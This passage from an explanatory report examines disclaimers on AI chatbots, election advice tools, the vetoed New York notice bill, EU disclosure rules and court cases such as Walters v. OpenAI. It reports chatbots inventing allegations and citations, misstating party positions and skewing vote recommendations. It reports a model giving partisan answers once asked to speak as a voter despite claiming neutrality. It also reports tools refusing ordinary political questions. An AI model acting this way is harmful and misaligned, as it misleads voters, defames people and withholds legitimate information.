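Dormuth and colleagues quote both tools' promises but no disclaimer from either site, so their audit can't show how often users saw a warning alongside a wrong answer. The wahl.chat developers publicly defended the tool by saying that users can check its answers. Asked about objectivity in *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide* (Huber, 2025), the developer Michel Schimpf replied that "you always need your own common sense" and that users could reach the manifesto with one click. The interview appeared four days before the election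 and does not mention the audit.

A voter who clicked through to the right page of the SPD's manifesto would have seen the error about Ukraine. Checking the source might not have helped with wahl.chat's answer on heating. The FDP had said in the Wahl-O-Mat that new heaters should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. wahl.chat found a passage in which the party praised climate-friendly heating and "technological openness", and inferred that the party "could be opposed" to allowing such heaters. In German politics, "technological openness" usually signals resistance to banning any particular technology. A voter who didn't know this could have read the genuine passage and still accepted the false conclusion.

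The words "could be opposed" were an answer-level cue that the assistant was inferring the party's position. When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, the answer began with "No" and then repeated the same cautious text. Many voters will have stopped reading at "No". An assistant that is guessing should say so first, for example with "The manifesto doesn't settle this, but ...".

Emmanuel Müller, one of the Dortmund researchers, called for certification of such tools. Certification could keep the worst tools away from voters, but it would have to be quick. The Wahl-O-Mat's statements appeared only 17 days before the election, and wahl.chat's answers changed within two days. A fixed set of test questions that developers had to rerun after every update would be more useful than a single certificate.

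General chatbots now do similar work without being part of a manifesto assistant. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, November 2026) reports how Gemini 3 Flash advised 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences. Following the advice would have led most of them to a party closer to their views. But the model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

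This makes a bias notice hard to write. When Dormuth's team asked three other models for their own opinions on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the models agreed with the Greens 79% of the time and with the AfD 28%. A notice that chatbots lean left would have matched those answers but misled people who asked Gemini for a recommendation. The models and tasks differed, so an operator needs to test its tool on the task it will perform before telling users which way it leans.

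### When people trust the name on the tool

Users' trust in a government website can undermine its disclaimers. The UK's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, an experimental bot that answers questions using the government's website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, published in January 2024, it reported that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK.

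The service did not report how many users reacted this way, and it had no comparison group that saw the same bot under an unfamiliar name. Still, the reaction is reasonable, since official websites are usually reliable. A standard disclaimer copied from a commercial chatbot may be less effective on a government site, where people have more reason to expect correct answers.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which 331 people used a voting advice chatbot before the 2024 European Parliament election. Participants generally found the chatbot informative and easy to use, but they wanted more transparency. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the model to suggest websites when it was unsure of election facts. This is more useful than a permanent disclaimer if the model can detect its own uncertainty, which it often can't when a deadline has changed.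 The trial didn't include a version without this instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

### Declining to answer

In elections, the main alternative to a disclaimer is to decline the question and point to an official source. For *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Democracy Reporting International asked six chatbots 22 questions in German and English about the electoral process and political topics in Germany. Gemini and Copilot declined the questions about the electoral process in both languages, as the group had recommended chatbots do. The group found that the other four had limited ability to answer accurately.

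The case for declining to answer is strongest for practical facts, such as election deadlines. Official election websites already list the correct dates, so a chatbot's answer adds little and could be wrong. A refusal also protects people who don't read disclaimers.

The main drawback of declining to answer is that some people will give up. As with a disclaimer on a voting deadline, declining saves votes only if fewer people give up than the chatbot would have misled. At Dewey Digital's rate of 5.9%, the chatbot would seriously mislead 59 of 1,000 voters. If 20 of the 1,000 gave up, declining would save 39 votes, but if 100 gave up, it would lose 41.

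A refusal works like a disclaimer that everyone obeys, so it can do more good or more harm than an ordinary disclaimer. When a tool refuses to answer, a direct link to the right page matters more than how the refusal is worded. A refusal without a link may send people to another chatbot that answers less accurately.

The case for declining to answer is much weaker for questions about party positions. No official website can summarize in a few sentences how six parties differ on rents, and reading six manifestos takes hours. When wahlweise blocked the statement on abortion, it withheld an ordinary political fact from voters who may have cared about it more than anything else. Operators also tend to choose badly which questions their tools refuse. MyCity refused questions about city services, and in Dewey Digital's audit, questions in Spanish failed more than twice as often as the same questions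 in English.

A compromise is to put the official link first and then answer the question. Democracy Reporting International summarizes similar guidelines, under which chatbots should rely on official sources, encourage users to consult them, and warn that an AI generated the text. This helps people who would have given up after a refusal, but it may still show them a wrong answer. For a registration deadline, a chatbot could give only the link and a short description of what the voter will find there.

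### Warnings that vary and vanish

Some warnings are part of the answer the model writes, and these are less dependable than a fixed line on the page because the model may not include them every time. After a tenant lawyer posted an answer from the MyCity bot about withholding rent, The Markup asked the bot the same question twice, in identical words. Both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer had posted, and one of them warned that the bot was "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer".

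A change in the prompt can also remove such a warning. When Dormuth and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for its view of a political statement, it replied that as an AI it could not give personal opinions. When they asked it to answer as a voter, it gave clear answers, which agreed with the SPD's positions 86% of the time. The first reply served as an assurance of neutrality, but the later answers suggest that users should not have relied on it.

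Warnings inside answers can disappear almost completely as companies release new models. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put the same medical questions to successive generations of models in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. In answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

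Companies removed or lost the reminders in chatbot answers that the chatbot is not a doctor. Users may have lost little protection, since the models had become more accurate and a standing line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could remain at the bottom of the screen. But people are more likely to read a reminder in the answer itself. Companies also did not announce the change, so people who had learned to expect a reminder could take its absence as a sign that the answer was safe.

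The same could happen to warnings in political answers, and nobody would notice unless someone asked each new model the same questions. Wording on a website can be lost just as easily. The history of the MyCity disclaimer is known mainly because journalists saved screenshots of the page before and after the city changed it. An audit of a political chatbot should also save screenshots, and record the answers, the date, the exact text of every warning and where it appeared.

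## Laws, vetoes and court decisions on disclaimers

Chatbot companies can usually reword or drop their disclaimers without telling anyone, because few laws require them. In 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill that would have required a notice of possible error, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it. European law requires a different kind of notice, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI. Disclaimers have helped at least one operator defend itself in court, although in experiments they have done little to change how users treat an answer.

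### The false accusations behind the New York bill

The bill followed false claims by Meta's chatbot about New York legislators. According to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024), reporters gave the chatbot the names of more than a dozen legislators, each with the words "sexual harassment", and it invented allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them. Those falsely accused included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who chaired the committee and subcommittee responsible for AI bills.

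Checking for source links would not have been a reliable way to spot the chatbot's false answers. The reporters noticed that the invented stories never came with links, while correct answers to more direct questions often did. But when the state attorney general's office ran its own test, the chatbot cited nonexistent articles from The New York Times and CBS News, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot’s false accusations* (2024).

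Meta responded that it already told users that answers "may be inaccurate or inappropriate". If so, the chatbot that prompted the bill already had the kind of notice the bill would require. A reader who took that notice seriously would still have had to check independently whether a particular senator had been accused. Nobody measured how many readers believed the stories, so the notice may have helped.

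### What the bill required

Vanel introduced the first version, New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A10103B* (2024), a week after the Meta story. Both sponsors tried again in January 2025, and legislators then softened the text considerably. The table compares the original version of New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) with the final text in New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 3411-B* (2025). It takes the original penalty from a law firm's summary, Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

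| | January 2025 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the message | Warning | Notice |
| Content | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs "may be inaccurate" |
| Display | Conspicuous, and designed to "consistently apprise the user" | "Clearly and conspicuously" on the user interface |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 | $1,000 per violation |

The Assembly passed the bill on January 28, 2026, and the Senate passed it on March 9, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. It would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The "owner, licensee or operator" of any generative AI system would have had the duty, and the bill did not limit it to particular uses, as National Law Review's *AI in the Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) notes.

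Each user who didn't get the notice would have counted as a separate violation "for each instance", so an operator that failed to show it once to each of 10,000 people could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million. The bill did not settle whether every question counted as an instance. If so, the total could have been several times higher.

The bill would have changed little for users of the largest chatbots. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, notes that ChatGPT already displays an accuracy warning, while Grok has one in its terms but not on the screen where people type. The bill would not have required operators to tell people to check answers, as ChatGPT does, or to say where to check them.

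### Free speech and the veto

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill, partly on compelled-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them, and CCIA argued that courts accept mandatory warnings only when the science is beyond dispute, as it is for cigarettes. NetChoice, another technology trade group, saw "major First Amendment concerns" in an earlier version of the bill.

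CCIA overstated the legal test. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* gives governments more room to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, provided that the requirement is well justified and not too burdensome. A warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate is uncontroversial, since OpenAI and Meta already tell their users so. A federal district court also recently upheld a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, although an appeal was pending when Troutman Pepper Locke described the case.

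The stronger constitutional objection was that the bill was too broad. A price is a commercial statement, but the bill also covered AI systems that generate fiction, music and fantasy pictures. A notice that a picture of a dragon "may be inaccurate" makes no sense, and courts protect artistic work more strongly than advertising.

In its letter, CCIA objected to the phrase "consistently apprise" and the undefined word "inappropriate", but legislators had already removed both. Its complaint about voice assistants did apply to the bill that passed, which required operators to "display" a notice but didn't say how a tool without a screen should do so.

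The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, raised more accurate practical objections in its letter *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026). It argued that a notice on every output would lead some people to ignore it and others to distrust correct answers, as general warnings did in experiments with news headlines. The argument isn't wrong just because the council's members had an obvious interest in avoiding the requirement.

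Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that applied "regardless of context" and could raise "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". In particular, she objected that it would cover artistic or expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. Campbell reports that Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill.

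Vanel replied that he thought he had worked with the industry to find language flexible enough for different platforms. He hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027: "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that."

That may be realistic, because Hochul supports some mandatory disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reports that her January budget included identification tags for AI-generated content, with similar tags for political material. She objected to a universal notice about accuracy, not to telling people where content came from.

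### The European duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires disclosure of AI use but no warning about errors. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organizations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose when an AI has generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

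Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying only one of the article's requirements, machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market. The disclosures voters would see are therefore in force as of December 2026.

The rule on public-interest text has a large exception. A publisher needs no label if the text has had human review or editorial control, provided someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for a visible mark in a consistent place and for publishers who relied on the exception to record who had approved the text and when.

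A news site that publishes an AI-written comparison of party manifestos, for example, must label it unless an editor has checked it and taken responsibility for it. This exception applies even if the editor missed a mistake. The label could therefore give readers a weak clue about quality, but only if they know about the exception, and few probably do.

A chatbot's answer to one voter is harder to classify, because sending text to a single person may not count as publishing it. If it doesn't, the main notice the operator must give the voter is that the chatbot is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, nearly all participants knew this without a label.

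### An airline's liability for its chatbot

A Canadian decision shows how a chatbot's operator can be liable for a wrong answer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

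In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had negligently misled a customer through its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

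Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as a sign that disclosure gives organizations only limited protection. The case is weak evidence for this because the tribunal did not rule on a warning that the chatbot could be wrong. With a prominent disclaimer, Air Canada could have argued that relying on the chatbot's answer was unreasonable, but it is unknown whether that argument would have succeeded.

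The decision is more informative about source links. OpenAI defends ChatGPT's election answers partly by pointing out that users can inspect the sources. Air Canada's chatbot also linked to a page with the right answer, and the airline still lost. But other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and a voter who misses a deadline would find it much harder to put a monetary value on the loss than a passenger with a receipt.

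### How the warnings counted in Walters v. OpenAI

A court ruled directly on OpenAI's disclaimers in a case brought by someone ChatGPT had made false claims about. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarizes the facts. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first responded that it could not open the link. After several more attempts, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. The real lawsuit was unrelated to this accusation.

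Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. ChatGPT's warnings mattered to the first two, in different ways, but not to the third.

The first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. In the passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason relied on both the "repeated disclaimers" and Riehl's past experience of "flat-out fictional responses". Riehl had other reasons to doubt the output. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. He also sat on the foundation's board, already had a copy of the real complaint, and found within 90 minutes that the story was false.

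This part of the ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that small print alone defeats a claim. The most useful warnings Riehl received were about the specific task he had set, so they were closer to answer-level cues than to a disclaimer. He also had inside knowledge that a New Yorker typing a senator's name into Meta's chatbot would not have had.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, partly because it had worked to reduce hallucinations and partly because of its "robust and recurrent warnings to users", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). The warnings counted as evidence of care whether or not anyone believed them. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent things. Cason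 answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company was. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to meet the higher standard of "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or was aware that it probably was.

The third ground was that Walters, by his own admission, had suffered no damage. OpenAI would have won on this ground even if ChatGPT had carried no disclaimer. Goldman, a law professor, concludes that only limited lessons can be drawn from such a poor case, but also observes that if disclaimers are enough to rule out defamation, this type of lawsuit is "moot".

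A clinic at New York University's law school had warned the court against that outcome. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) supported neither side and argued that a disclaimer is only one of the circumstances that determine how readers understand a statement. They pointed out that OpenAI also marketed ChatGPT as reliable, and that ChatGPT had contradicted its own statements about its limits during Riehl's conversation. New York City's MyCity bot later contradicted the warning on its page in much the same way. A court that considered only the disclaimer would miss what had encouraged the user to believe the answer.

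AEI, an American think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling, which gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. But a company can get much of the ruling's legal protection from a notice that hardly anybody reads. Correcting the answers costs more and may add little to its legal defense.

The defense could weaken as chatbots improve. Tedone (2026) suggests in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that once people trust a chatbot in their daily work, courts may find it harder to assume that reasonable users doubt it. In England, someone in Walters's position might lose for another reason, because claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. That is difficult when a false statement reaches only one person, who doesn't believe it.

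### Accuracy under data protection law

European data protection law gives disclaimers less weight. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. In 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering his children. The group argued that a small notice about possible mistakes does not satisfy this duty.

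A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had taken a similar position in a 2024 report on ChatGPT. It said that operators should tell users that output may be biased or made up, to help them avoid misreading it, but that such warnings are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The report's views are preliminary and do not bind the courts.

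The operators' best argument is that how accurate a tool needs to be depends on its purpose. Britain's data protection regulator took this approach in a 2024 consultation. A story-writing program can invent details about people if its users understand that it does so, and a clear notice helps them understand. The argument is much less useful to the operator of a voter guide, because people use voter guides to get facts.

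The accuracy duty would also cover only errors about identifiable living people, such as a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn or faced charges. A wrong registration deadline or a distorted summary of a party's tax policy is not personal data, so a voter would need another legal basis to complain about it.

### Passing a legal test without changing a belief

Each of these rules gives a notice a different job, and most can be met without changing what anybody believes.

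| Rule or case | What matters about a notice | Must it change users' beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| New York bill (vetoed) | Whether the operator displays it clearly | No |
| Article 50 | Whether people know that an AI is involved | Only about the AI's involvement |
| *Walters*, meaning | Whether a reader in Riehl's position would take the output as fact | In part; Riehl's disbelief counted |
| *Walters*, fault | Whether giving it was part of taking reasonable care | No |
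| Data protection, task force's view | Useful for transparency, insufficient for accuracy | No; the data must still be accurate |

The companies' arguments in Albany and Georgia show how far the two purposes can diverge. CCIA told Hochul that constant repetition makes people more likely to ignore a warning completely, but OpenAI benefited in Georgia because it had repeated its warnings. Both arguments can be correct, since a court can treat a warning as evidence of care without considering whether it works on most people.

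A warning can also shift responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts in several countries that have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI, treating these as the lawyers' failure to check rather than an excusable error by the tool. That is reasonable for professionals, who are paid to check and know where to look. Voters have neither advantage, and they face the consequences of a missed deadline whether or not anyone blames them.

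### The case for a compulsory notice

A compulsory notice could still be worthwhile. The duty is easy to meet for a chatbot with a screen, and it would extend the notice to products that don't display one, such as Grok. A law would also stop companies from quietly removing the notice, as they have done with medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers. Officials can check for an on-screen notice far more easily than they can test thousands of answers.

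People may also have a right to the information even if most of them ignore it. Few shoppers read the list of ingredients, but it is valuable to someone with an allergy. A disclaimer could similarly help a first-time user who doesn't know that chatbots invent facts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a disclaimer puts the same warning on every answer and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

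The greater risk is that a compulsory notice protects operators from legal claims. Cigarette warnings are a precedent. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a federal labeling law blocked some claims that tobacco companies should have warned smokers more fully. New York's bill did not address whether showing the notice would help an operator in court. A new version could keep the notice but state that showing it is no defense against a claim over a wrong answer.

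Vanel and Hochul could address several of the other objections by limiting the duty to tools that answer factual questions and by defining "conspicuously". New York's pricing law defines the term, requiring its disclosure to appear in the same medium as the price, close to it and at the same time. Under a similar definition, a voice assistant would have to give a spoken notice.

The American Fintech Council proposed a different limit, under which any future law would focus on general-purpose AI systems. Such a law would cover ChatGPT but could leave out a purpose-built election assistant, even if the assistant made more mistakes about the parties than ChatGPT did.
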